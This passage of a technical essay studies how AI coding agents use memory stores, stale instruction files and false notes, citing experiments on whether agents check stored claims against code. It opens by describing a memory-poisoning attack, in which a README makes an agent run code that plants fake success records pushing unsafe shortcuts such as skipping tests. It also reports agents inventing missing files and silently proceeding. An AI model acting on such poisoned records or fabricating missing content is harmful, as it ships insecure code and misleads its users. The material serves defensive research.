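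The attack plants false records of success in the agent's memory. The attacker supplies ordinary-looking documentation, such as a README file, containing code that the agent runs. That code builds a memory store that mixes harmless records with poisoned ones, which present an unsafe shortcut as proven practice. Srivastava and He tested this on DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, with GPT-4o. They found that a small number of poisoned records made up a large share of what the harness retrieved for harmless requests, and they report that the agent adopted unsafe practices such as skipping tests.

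The finding about retrieval supports the second of the three steps (write, retrieve and use). The evidence for the third step is weaker, because the threat model assumes that an agent trusts retrieved records and imitates them without checking. It also assumes that the agent will run code it finds in documentation, which many harnesses allow only with the user's approval.

A false example is harder to check against a project than a false name. An agent can search the code and find that `validate_token()` no longer exists, but this won't reveal that a previous run should have tested for expired tokens and didn't, since the saved steps may all have happened exactly as recorded. If the agent copies a bad example and the run counts as a success, the harness saves the new run too, so one poisoned record can produce others that no attacker wrote.

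### The note has to reach the model

A false note can change the code only if the harness includes it in the model's context. In the formula, an unread note is not part of $R$. In the run where Saha's agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, the four notes in the store could not have misled it even if they had been false.

In one of the runs where the harness injected the notes, the agent's first three tool calls fetched the full text of the three notes listed in the injected index. In another, the agent searched the store once and then worked from what it had received. The index had room for only three of the four notes, and the agent worked out the content of the fourth by exploring the code. This single case suggests that an agent without a note may find the fact for itself. All the notes were true, however, so these runs can't show what the agent would have done with a false one.

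An injected false note can also outlast a true fact that the agent has just read. In a separate experiment, Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts about a project, deleted the file that contained them, and had it do so much file auditing that the harness had to summarise the conversation 108 times. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108. When the harness instead stored the same facts and injected them again after each summary, they arrived intact all 138 times.

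Suppose an agent learns about `verify_token()` from `auth/tokens.py`, but the harness later summarises the session and leaves the name out. A harness that injects stored notes after every summary would then put the false note back into a context that no longer contains the correction. The agent might reopen the file, as Saha's agents sometimes did. Across nine runs of the feature task, they reread files 61 times within a session, and 24 of those rereads were of content they had already read before a summary. But four of the nine runs had no rereads, although the harness had summarised each of those four at least once.

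### The login token, step by step

In variant A, the team has renamed the function. The model starts work on the invoice page with the note in its context and nothing about the project in its parametric memory. It imports `validate_token()`, and Python's error message enters the context.

This reflects the current code and contradicts the false part of the note. If the model then looks up the new name, the false memory adds only a few extra tool calls, but it will add them again in the next session unless someone also corrects the note.

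The recovery isn't certain. An agent could make the import work by writing its own `validate_token()`, much as one model in the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues recreated missing files and invented their contents. The error message would then go away, but the page's safety would depend on what the invented function does.

In variant B, where the team split the function in two, the model writes the same import, which causes no error because the old name still exists.

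The edit also required knowing that `validate_token()` no longer checks the expiry time, and neither source included that fact. Even if one counts the function's name as covered, the coherence debt is 1. The gap is easy to miss because the note says the project "checks login tokens" with this function, which seems to cover expiry too.

The passing tests then make a correction less likely. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the larger model left the code alone most often after reports of passing tests. That was the right response because the programs in the study were correct, but here it leaves the bug in place.

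The session ends with a successful test run unless the agent reads the function body closely or reads an existing page that calls `verify_token()`. A harness that saves successful runs as examples would store this one, and the next agent to build a page would find both the stale note and a worked example that matches it.

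## Is a wrong memory worse than no memory?

A team that no longer trusts its notes can delete them, but whether that helps depends on what the agent does without them.

An agent working on the invoice page without a note about login tokens has a reason to search the `auth/` folder, where it will probably find the right function and existing pages that call it. The stale note removes that reason. Mohammadi and colleagues write that a missing fact leaves a gap, while a stale one "injects error with authority".

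The argument holds only if an agent without a note searches instead of guessing, the project contains the answer, and the agent recognises it. If the agent would have guessed wrong anyway, the false note may not have made the result any worse.

### A stale standard against no standard

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the argument with coding conventions. They built a project whose existing code followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents and recording the time zone with every timestamp. Some agents received a written standard that agreed with the code, some received one that required the worse practice, and some received no standard. The researchers counted how often the agents' new code followed the better practice.

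| What the agent had | Decisions that followed the better practice | Difference from no standard |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% | +67 points |
| Only code that showed the convention | 33% | – |
| A standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% | −33 points |

The three conditions had ten trials each and produced 3,385 decisions in total. In the top and bottom rows, every trial gave the same result. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place, because the file stops agents from learning the convention from the code.

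The contrast is stark, even though decisions within one trial are related, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,385. But it concerns rules that the experimenters planted. An agent that divides money into fractions because a planted standard requires it is following instructions, and the code runs. The experiment didn't include false descriptions, such as a wrong function name.

The rate in the middle row is also surprisingly low. Agents followed the better practice only a third of the time, even with good examples in the project and nothing to contradict them. Every condition included those examples, so some of that third may come from the models' own habits instead. Compared with having no standard, a correct standard raised the rate twice as much as a stale one lowered it. It makes sense to delete a standard that a team knows is out of date, but a team with only a vague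 suspicion risks deleting a correct one, which could do more damage than keeping a stale one.

### What agents do with a gap

In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed facts instead of falsifying them. Each project contained eight groups of three Python files, and each group depended on a number stored in a separate file. They removed the number from some groups by deleting its file or replacing the file's contents with a stub of the same length. They also hid the tests, which would have revealed the numbers.

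The median trial passed all 32 tests when no number was missing and lost exactly four tests for each missing number, so it passed none when all eight were missing. The agents seem to have looked for the missing numbers, which were nowhere in the project. Reads of the withheld files rose from 5.5 to 10 to 13 as more numbers went missing, although part of that rise may only reflect there being more files to look for.

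Agents reacted very differently when all eight files were deleted. Mohammadi and colleagues recorded whether each agent reported that it was blocked, created the missing file, or went ahead in some other way. Opus, Fable, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic models, and opencode is another coding harness.

| Harness | Model | Reported being blocked | Went ahead in another way | Created the missing file |
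|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 trials | none | none |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 trials | 2 | none |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 trials | 6 | none |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 trials | 4 | 3 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 trials | 8 | none |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 trials | 6 | none |

Agents reported the problem in 17 of the 46 trials (37%). The four Anthropic models ran in the same harness, so the harness can't explain the difference between Opus and Haiku. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different harness, which may partly explain why neither reported the problem. With only six or eight trials per row, the exact rates are uncertain, but Haiku's rate was similar (13.5%) in a separate set of 96 trials. Half of those trials used a placeholder stating that the researchers had withheld the value for a trial, which made no detectable difference to how often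 Haiku reported being blocked.

The harm from a false note therefore depends on how the agent handles missing facts. GPT-5 in Codex produced wrong code every time the facts were missing, so a false number could hardly have made its results worse. Opus stopped and reported the missing file, so a developer could have supplied the number. If Opus had found a false number in its notes, it might have used it and produced wrong code. Nobody has tested this, but if Opus did so, false notes would do the most damage to the agents that handle missing facts best.

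A guess may also be easier to catch than a stale note. If an agent invents a name for the token function, the name probably won't exist and the resulting error will be obvious, unlike the error from the stale name in variant B.

### When the code has no answer

Some useful facts aren't in the code. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built a small project with two login modules that export the same function. The team had approved only one of them, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the team's decision, and an agent in a new session then had to choose a module to import. In five trials per condition, both Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the wrong module every time without the memory and never with it.

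If a team deleted this note, the agent could not recover the information by searching. The agents without the memory called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed. All ten guesses were wrong, which would happen only about once in a thousand times with coin flips, so the two models probably shared a preference for the module that the team had rejected. If the team had approved that module instead, the agents might have been right every time without any memory. The test shows that a correct note can supply information that no search would recover, but the size of the improvement depends on which module was the right one.

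Muku didn't test a false note. Such a note would presumably have led the agent to the rejected module, where it also went without a note.

Instead of deleting a doubtful note, a team could keep it and warn the agent that it may be out of date. Another of Muku's tests suggests that a warning alone may not help. One agent renamed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. A second agent wrote code to add up invoices, but its copy of the project still had the old field and it had no way to look up the new one. As the second agent, Opus 4.8 failed all 15 trials without a warning. It also failed all 15 when the harness warned it that a teammate might be editing the file, although its replies showed that it knew something might change. When it received the exact new field, with an instruction to use it, it succeeded in all 15. That last condition also changed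 the timing of the information and the order in which the two pieces of work went into the project, so the detail alone may not explain the improvement.

### The net effect on real projects

A memory store in everyday use mixes true, stale and irrelevant notes. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of such a mixture, using tasks from the history of 12 public Python projects. For each task, an agent first worked through 3 to 35 earlier tasks from the same project while a memory system took notes. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt the new task three times. They used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared five memory systems with no memory.

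They tested 133 hard tasks, which the agent had mostly failed without memory, and 50 easy ones, which it had mostly solved. Besides the success rate, they calculated two figures called Rescue and Harm:

$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3-k_i)\,m_i, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i\,(3-m_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $k_i$ is the number of successes in three runs of task $i$ without memory, and $m_i$ is the number in three runs with it. For each task, the formulas pair every run without memory with every run with memory, which makes nine pairs. Rescue is the share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeded, and Harm is the share in which only the run without memory did. Rescue minus Harm is the change in the success rate.

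The table shows averages over the five memory systems.

| Tasks | Earlier work in the memory | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Rescue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Related tasks only | 35.3% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Hard | Related and unrelated tasks | 35.3% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Hard | Longer project history | 35.3% | 40.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Easy | Related tasks only | 94.0% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
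| Easy | Related and unrelated tasks | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Easy | Longer project history | 94.0% | 93.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

On the hard tasks, memory helped overall, although Harm cancelled 60–70% of the Rescue. On the easy tasks there was little to gain, and success fell slightly whenever the history included unrelated work. Weighting the averages across all 344 tasks (133 hard and 211 easy) gives a gain of only about one to two percentage points.

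Harm doesn't measure false notes, and part of it is due to chance. A task that the agent solves in two of three runs both with and without memory adds equally to Rescue and Harm, although the memory changed nothing. To find failures that memory had caused, Chen and colleagues read failed attempts with memory on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without it. In 115 of those attempts, the memory had visibly shaped the decision that failed. If they read every failure, that is about 3% of the runs on those tasks.

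Most often, the agent applied an earlier solution to the wrong part of the code. In other cases it relied on an assumption that didn't hold for the new task, extended an old solution further than the task required, or kept using a remembered approach despite evidence against it. A note can lead to any of these failures even if it was true of the task it came from, so removing every false statement from a memory store would not remove all of the harm.

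Chen and colleagues also ran 29 other memory systems on 150 of the tasks, once each. The agent solved 47.8% without memory and between 46.0% and 52.7% with it. Twenty-two systems did better than no memory and seven did worse. Repeated runs without memory varied by about 1.5 points, so many of these differences could be chance. The mix of tasks also favoured memory, because 120 of the 150 were hard. All these results come from one agent with one model, and a model that reassesses its notes more carefully might show less Harm.

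### When is a doubtful note worth keeping?

A memory store can be useful overall and still contain notes that a team should delete. Whether to keep a note depends on how likely it is to be true, how much it helps if true, and how much harm it does if false.

Suppose a note is true with probability $p$. Compared with having no note, it saves $g$ minutes if it is true and costs $l$ minutes if it is false. An agent that relies on the note without checking it saves $pg - (1-p)l$ minutes on average. That is positive when

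$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

In an invented example, the agent needs 4 minutes to find the token function by itself, and repairing code written from a false note takes 40 minutes. A true note saves the search, so $g = 4$. A false note adds 40 minutes of repair but also saves the search, so $l = 36$. The threshold is 36/40, or 0.9. If more than one in ten such notes is false, an agent that never checks them would do better without them.

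Now suppose that a live check takes $c$ minutes and always catches a false note, after which the agent searches as it would have without a note. Checking then saves $pg - c$ minutes on average. This is better than relying on the note unchecked when $(1-p)l > c$, which for $c = 1$ means $p$ below about 0.97. It is also better than deleting the note when $pg > c$, which for the same $c$ means $p$ above 0.25.

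| Chance that the note is true | Average minutes saved, unchecked | Average minutes saved, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | −16.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | −28.0 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, a false note is worse than none, but a note that might be false is usually worth keeping if the agent checks it. Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of statements about file locations were wrong. At that rate, $p$ would be about 0.98 for such notes, just above the break-even point for a one-minute check. No comparable figure exists for statements about what a function does.

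The example assumes that an agent without a note always finds the right answer, which the experiments contradict. Let $s$ be the time the agent spends searching without a note, $q$ the probability that it still gets the fact wrong, and $L$ the cost of repairing the resulting code, whether the error came from a note or from a guess. Having no note then costs $s + qL$ on average, which is what a true note saves. A false note costs $L$ instead, so $g + l = L$ and the threshold becomes

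$$p > 1 - q - \frac{s}{L}.$$

With $s = 4$, $L = 40$ and $q = 0$, this gives a threshold of 0.9, as before. The threshold is lower when the agent is more likely to be wrong without a note. If it gets the fact wrong a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 0.65. In the experiment with coding standards, agents without a standard chose the worse practice in 67% of decisions, so, ignoring search time, a standard is worth keeping if the chance that it is correct is above a third. In Muku's test with two login modules, agents without the memory were always wrong, so a note with any chance of being true was an improvement.

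The harm from a false note also depends on whether the error is visible or silent. In variant A, where the old function is gone, the import fails at once. The agent might spend a minute on the error message and then search as it would have without a note. That makes $l = 1$, and with $g = 4$ the threshold for using the note unchecked drops to 0.2. A one-minute check is never worthwhile here, because the failed import reveals the error just as quickly.

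In variant B, where the old function no longer checks the expiry time, nothing fails. Someone may later need ten hours to find the flaw, fix it and work out who got in with an expired token. With $l = 600$, the unchecked threshold rises to about 0.993. A perfect one-minute check would save time on average for any $p$ below 0.998, but a quick search only confirms that a function with the expected name exists. A check that catches a share $d$ of false notes saves time on average when $d(1-p)l$ is above $c$, and for the quick search $d$ is close to zero. Reading the function and some existing pages that check tokens might take three minutes and reveal the problem, but then even a true note saves only one minute compared with having none. When an error would be silent, a note may be more useful for showing the agent where to look than for giving it the answer.

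The rule treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of a developer's and covers only one use of the note. If a check leads someone to correct the note, later sessions benefit too, so checking is worth more than the table suggests. An anchor could also reduce the time spent checking, because the agent would only have to recheck notes whose code had changed.

A true note may save less time than a developer expects. The five memory systems in *MemDev-Bench* left the number of steps per task roughly unchanged. Giving the agent complete transcripts of earlier work cut its steps by about a third, but multiplied the input text by 2.5 to 5 on the hard tasks. If a note's main benefit is a better solution rather than a faster one, $g$ has to include the value of preventing failures.

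An average value of $p$ can't be used to judge notes that an attacker has planted. An attacker would choose a statement that causes a damaging silent error and would try to make it look like the many true notes around it. An agent that checked only the notes that seem doubtful would then miss the most damaging ones.

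## Do agents check a stored claim against the code?

Agents can check a stored claim against the code, and GitHub reports that its own agents do. But in the most detailed independent test, agents usually acted on an outdated claim before discovering the problem.

An agent that starts on the invoice page with the stale note about `validate_token()` in its context could find the mistake in several ways. It could do a live check, which means opening `auth/tokens.py` before writing the call to see whether the function still does what the note claims. It could open an existing page for another reason, such as copying the layout, and notice `verify_token()` there. It could also write the call, run the code and learn of the mistake from the error message. However, it might finish the page without finding the mistake.

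Scoring only the finished code doesn't distinguish the first three, because all of them can end with correct code. The difference matters in variant B, where no error message will appear, so the agent can discover that the stored claim is wrong only by checking deliberately or happening to read the right file.

No independent experiment appears to have planted a wrong function name in a memory store and recorded whether the agent looked it up. GitHub has planted false facts about code, but in a test of its own product. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through bug fixes in projects whose instruction files contained a real outdated line. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched real coding sessions for cases where an agent kept relying on a fact that no longer held. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether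 a model notices that new information has made an old memory false, but its memories describe people, not code.

The table shows which behaviours each of these could detect.

| Evidence | Checked before use | Found by accident while reading | Found after an error | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's test | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
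| Peng and colleagues' audit | No | No | No | Yes, or found and ignored |
| *STALE* | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Copilot's test with planted facts

GitHub prompts Copilot's agent to read the lines cited for a stored fact before applying it. If the code contradicts the fact, or a cited line doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the code supports the fact and the fact is useful, the agent can store it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered a separate background service to clean up the memory store, but expected it to be complex and costly, and Copilot would still have needed a check at the time of use. In GitHub's tests, the few extra file reads caused no significant delay.

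GitHub tested its memory system by planting facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code locations. It reports that in all test cases the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories. But GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, the models or the tasks, and it sells the product it was testing.

The planted facts were also easy to catch because they cited nonexistent lines. An agent can discover this by opening the file, without evaluating the fact itself. The stale note in variant B would be harder to catch, because a citation to the first line of `validate_token()` would lead the agent to a real function with the right name.

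One of GitHub's own examples has a similar gap. An agent stores the fact that the API version number must match across three files, and cites a line in each. A later agent can open those lines and see that the numbers currently match, but not that they have to. A citation can therefore be enough to verify a description of the code, but not a rule about it.

GitHub also tested memory on ordinary work. It filled the store with notes from earlier tasks, deliberately including too many from abandoned branches. Memory raised the precision of Copilot's code review (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. These gains aren't evidence that the agents checked their notes, because an agent that never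 checked could also gain from a store in which most notes are true.

### Following an outdated line

Mehtiyev and colleagues looked for public projects whose instruction file contained a line that had been true until someone moved the code, and studied three. In pyflow, which analyses Python programs, the file gave the command `pytest tests/ifds` for running a group of tests that had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. In aghub, a Rust project, the first step of the procedure for adding an agent named a folder that had moved to a separate package. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction file named a file whose contents had moved to another file.

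The researchers prepared 22 small bugs in these projects and had agents fix each one with the outdated line in place, with the line corrected, and with the line removed. The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code. They ran each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The prompt contained only a bug report, so the line reached the model as it usually would, when the harness loaded the instruction file.

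| Outdated line | Used the old path, line left stale | Used it, line corrected | Used it, line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location (cog) | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents gave little sign of doubting the line. In 133 runs, they used an old path. They mentioned the instruction file beforehand in two of those runs and never opened it to reread the line.

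These figures still don't measure how often agents skip a check, because using a path also tests it. An agent that lists a folder's contents finds out at once whether the folder exists, and it has no easier way to check. But an agent can write a call to `validate_token()` without opening the file that defines the function, so checking the name is a separate step that it can skip.

The aghub results show more clearly how much the agents trusted the line. Half the bug reports described only a problem with the "agent descriptors", the code whose location the outdated procedure gives. With these reports, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. The other reports named the broken function and its current module. Haiku then usually searched for the function name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet used it in 12 of 20, even though its prompt included the current module.

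The outdated line caused only part of this. With the line removed, agents given the vaguer reports still tried the old folder in 20 of 40 runs, because they guessed its location from the project's structure. The line raised that number to 39. In pyflow, where almost no agent guessed the old test folder, the line caused nearly the whole effect.

None of the cog bugs required the file named in the outdated line, and the agents had the right file within two tool calls. The line was in their context throughout, but they didn't need it, so the zero for cog doesn't mean that they checked the line and rejected it.

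### When the error message gets lost

The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error code. But in every run that used the command, the agent sent the output through `tail` or `head`, which shorten long output, and the shell reported that program's successful exit code instead. Claude Code therefore marked none of these calls as errors. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, at least one call ran no tests.

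Sonnet's shortened output still contained the message that the folder was missing, but Haiku discarded all error messages in 16 of its 38 runs. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first test of its bug fix tested nothing, which never happened with the corrected command.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, agents recovered by running the real tests or reaching the current folder, typically two calls after the first mistake. They mostly did this by searching the project. Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with no line. In four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced identical patches in all 15 runs, so even a close reading of the new code would not have revealed the outdated command.

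The outdated test command led to a small increase in tool calls, but the evidence for this is weak. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also needed 7.8 calls with the command removed, because it had to work out how to run the tests. On aghub, the outdated line added about two calls when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect. It used fewer calls with the outdated test command (16.0) than with the corrected one (18.2), probably by chance.

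Two extra calls hardly matter in one session, but the next session will need them too unless someone corrects the line. Only 21 of the 133 final messages mentioned the problem, none recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Whether the agent told the user about the problem depended on when it ran into it. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet mostly ran into the missing test folder while testing its fix, and it told the user in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while trying to reproduce the bug, and never mentioned it.

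GitHub's agents, by contrast, corrected the planted memories. But Copilot's prompt asks for a correction and the agent has a tool for storing one, while the agents in Claude Code received only a bug report. In 22 of 120 runs on aghub, Haiku's final message pointed out other outdated parts of the instruction file, often adding that it had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug. These agents may have regarded the file as someone else's responsibility.

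Mehtiyev and colleagues caution against treating their figures as general rates, since they studied only three lines, small bugs and two models from one company. In every case the old path had disappeared, as the old function name does in variant A, so an agent could hardly finish the work without noticing that something was missing. The study has no equivalent of variant B.

### Old facts in real coding sessions

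To see whether something similar happens in everyday use, Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents. They had a model look for chains of four events: a fact comes up, the agent later acts on it, evidence appears that the fact no longer applies, and something visibly goes wrong. The model found 60 possible chains, and 40 remained after the cited passages and their order were checked. In those 40, the agent kept acting on the old fact despite the evidence.

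The audit found 40 chains in 100 sessions, but it can't show how often agents fail to check, because the model searched only for failures and did not count the cases where an agent noticed an outdated fact and dropped it. The definition also covers facts from earlier in the same conversation, which may never have been in a memory store.

Peng and colleagues call the chains "candidates" because a failure that follows an old fact may have another cause. Their own definition of a failure caused by a stored record is stricter. In slightly simplified notation, it requires

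$$D(\hat{r}) = 1, \qquad \hat{a} \neq a^*, \qquad J(\hat{a}) = 0.$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the stored record, and $D(\hat{r}) = 1$ means it is false or doesn't apply to the task. The agent proposes action $\hat{a}$ with this record, and would propose $a^*$ if the record were correct and everything else in its context were unchanged. $J(\hat{a}) = 0$ means the outcome is wrong or unsafe. In variant B, $\hat{r}$ is the stale note, $\hat{a}$ is a call to `validate_token()`, $a^*$ is a call to `verify_token()`, and the outcome is a page that accepts expired tokens.

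An audit of past sessions can't establish whether a false record changed what the agent did, because nobody reran the session with a correct record. An experiment can, but it still wouldn't show whether the agent checks the record against the code. If the agent does the same thing with a false record as with a true one, it may have looked at the code, or it may never have needed the record.

Peng and colleagues also built 150 test cases in which a coding agent had to work with false records about its software environment, its files or the project. In one example, the memory recorded a protected branch as unprotected, and the agent proposed a force push, which overwrites the branch's history. An ordinary agent handled 38.7% of the cases correctly. Adding the researchers' method for checking and repairing records raised this to 93.3%. The 38.7% may include cases in which the ordinary agent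 succeeded without checking the record.

### Noticing what is already in the context

An agent can also read evidence that contradicts a stored note and not connect the two. *STALE* tests this in conversations where a later remark makes an earlier memory false without referring to it, and the model has to work out that the memory no longer holds. For example, a user who once mentioned cycling to work might later mention a broken leg. Similarly, a coding agent might see in a recent change to `auth/tokens.py` that the expiry check has moved, and would have to realise that this affects a line in CLAUDE.md.

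A blog post by melodykoh, *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, reports that one leading model recognised an outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but only 30% when the question assumed it was still true. The post also reports that one memory system retrieved the updated fact in about 77% of cases but marked it as something to act on in about 3%.

These are second-hand figures about people's circumstances, so they don't predict how often a coding agent would notice a change in a function. The gap between 92% and 30% is still relevant, because a developer who asks for an invoice page takes the state of the project for granted and doesn't ask whether the note about login tokens is still true. The model has to consider that without being asked. A coding agent has an advantage over the models in such a test because it can open the file and look.

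### What the makers tell agents and users

The makers of Copilot, Codex and Claude Code acknowledge that stored information goes out of date, but they differ on who or what is responsible for checking it.

Copilot relies on the agent to check stored memories against the code. When GitHub released the feature as a public preview, it described the memories as "validated against the current codebase before use" (GitHub, 2026). Individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers now have the feature unless they opt out, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). GitHub promises in its documentation that "Only validated facts are used". Its engineers describe the check more modestly, as an instruction in the agent's prompt. A model usually follows such an instruction but can fail to, or can check badly.

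Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, and using a fact after a successful check may restart that period. This removes false notes that agents don't use, but it could preserve one that an agent has wrongly confirmed. For example, an agent might confirm the note in variant B after reading only the function's name.

Microsoft's code editor documentation, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, says an agent can vote for a Copilot memory it has verified, or vote against an outdated one and store a replacement. Microsoft advises users to point the agent to the current code and ask for a correction if a remembered convention is wrong. It asks users to check notes in the editor's older local memory files against the code themselves before moving them into shared project documents.

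Codex has a more selective rule. An early version of its memory prompt, in *Update read_path prompt (#11763)*, opened by recommending that the model use its notes whenever they were likely to help. Andi Liu revised the prompt in February 2026 to deal with stale facts, according to the change history in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex source code. The model now has to weigh how likely a fact is to have changed against the effort of checking it. It should verify local facts that are easy to check, and it may answer from an older memory if it makes clear where the information came from. If a stored detail turns out to be stale, the model should correct the memory file as well as its answer in the same turn.

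Few facts are easier to check than a function name, so this rule should favour searching for `validate_token()`. As Liu summarises it, though, the rule doesn't account for how much harm an error would do, which made most of the difference between variants A and B in the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. Liu based the change on "some staleness eval work" but gives no results. OpenAI's user documentation mentions none of this. It calls memories a "helpful local recall layer" and advises reviewing the memory files for secrets, not accuracy.

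Anthropic advises people writing a CLAUDE.md file to give instructions that are "concrete enough to verify", such as running `npm test` before committing. A rule like that can be verified only by seeing whether Claude followed it. The advice also makes descriptions easier to check, since an agent can look for a named folder but has little to check in a request to keep files organised. Gu argues that an agent should treat any retrieved note as a hypothesis until it has checked the current code, and cites Claude Code as a design that allows this because the agent can search and read the project at any time. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had tools to do this, but mostly searched after the old path had failed.

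Some independent memory tools give agents similar advice. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes one that tells agents to start from the stored summary and verify details of the current code "when correctness depends on them". The paper notes that nothing enforces this, and it doesn't measure whether agents comply.

### Why the results differ

Whether an agent discovers that a stored claim is wrong depends largely on the kind of claim. A wrong path or command usually fails on first use, so even an agent that never checks will find out. A wrong function name fails only if no function has that name. Some stored facts, such as whether the hosting service protects a branch, aren't in the project's files, so reading more code won't reveal that they are false.

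The task also matters because it determines which files the agent opens. An agent fixing a bug in the expiry check will read `auth/tokens.py` anyway and may notice the problem without looking for it. An agent working on the invoice page only needs to import from that file, so it can finish without reading it. In the aghub results, just naming the function in the bug report reduced the number of runs in which Haiku went to the outdated folder from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

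GitHub prompts Copilot to check stored facts and gives it the exact lines to read, while Claude Code gives the model the contents of CLAUDE.md as context and lets it decide whether to check them. That may explain why GitHub reports checks in every case and Mehtiyev and colleagues saw few signs of doubt. But different teams also ran the two tests, with different models and tasks, and GitHub's false facts came with faulty citations. A fair comparison would give both agents the same false note about a function that still exists and record whether they read the function before calling it.

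The model changes the result even within one harness. When the bug report was vague, Haiku and Sonnet went to the old aghub folder about equally often, but when the report named the function, Sonnet went there three times as often as Haiku. Sonnet also told the user about the missing test folder more often, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference.

An agent may notice that a stored claim contradicts the code and still follow the claim. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested coding conventions and found that Claude Code often acknowledged that the instruction file and the code disagreed, then followed the file.

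## Why do agents follow a stored instruction that the code contradicts?

An agent can read the current code, see that it contradicts a line in the instruction file, and follow the line anyway. Two teams have deliberately produced this behaviour, using coding conventions rather than facts such as function names. A convention specifies which of two ways to write code, such as showing progress messages with `print` or sending them to Python's `logging` module. Running the code usually won't show whether to follow the instruction or the existing code, because both versions run.

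### Thirty-nine trials without an exception

Mohammadi and colleagues built a project with a written standard, STYLE.md, containing ten engineering rules. The existing modules contradicted either four or all ten of them. The agent received a series of small programming tasks, each requiring new code to which the rules applied. In 39 trials, covering three models in one harness and a second harness, the agents followed the standard on every decision where it disagreed with the code (95% confidence interval 91% to 100%).

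Some of this could have been good judgment, since a capable model might store timestamps with a time zone whether or not a document requires it. The researchers therefore reversed the conflict in some trials, so the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, dividing money into fractions and reading the time without a time zone, and did worse than agents with no standard. They never edited the standard or the old code to remove the contradiction, and their preference for the standard didn't weaken as the tasks went on.

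The agents had both the stored standard and the code in their context window, so missing information can't explain why they followed the standard. Mohammadi and colleagues leave three explanations open. The agents may have treated the standard as more authoritative than the code, written rules may influence a model more than examples do, or the order in which the agents read the two may have mattered.

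### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu, in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested the same conflict with the instruction files that harnesses load automatically. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. The instruction file required one convention but all the existing code used another, as if the team had changed its practice and forgotten to update the file. Each feature involved four or five of these conflicts, drawn from 16 kinds.

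For every kind of choice, the file and the code conflicted in both directions. In some projects the file required `print` and the code used `logging`, and in others it was the reverse. A model that simply preferred `logging` would therefore have matched the file about half the time.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent ran on every project twice with the file unchanged and twice with an extra sentence in the file, described below, for 320 runs in total. The prompt contained only the feature request and didn't mention conventions.

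Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%.

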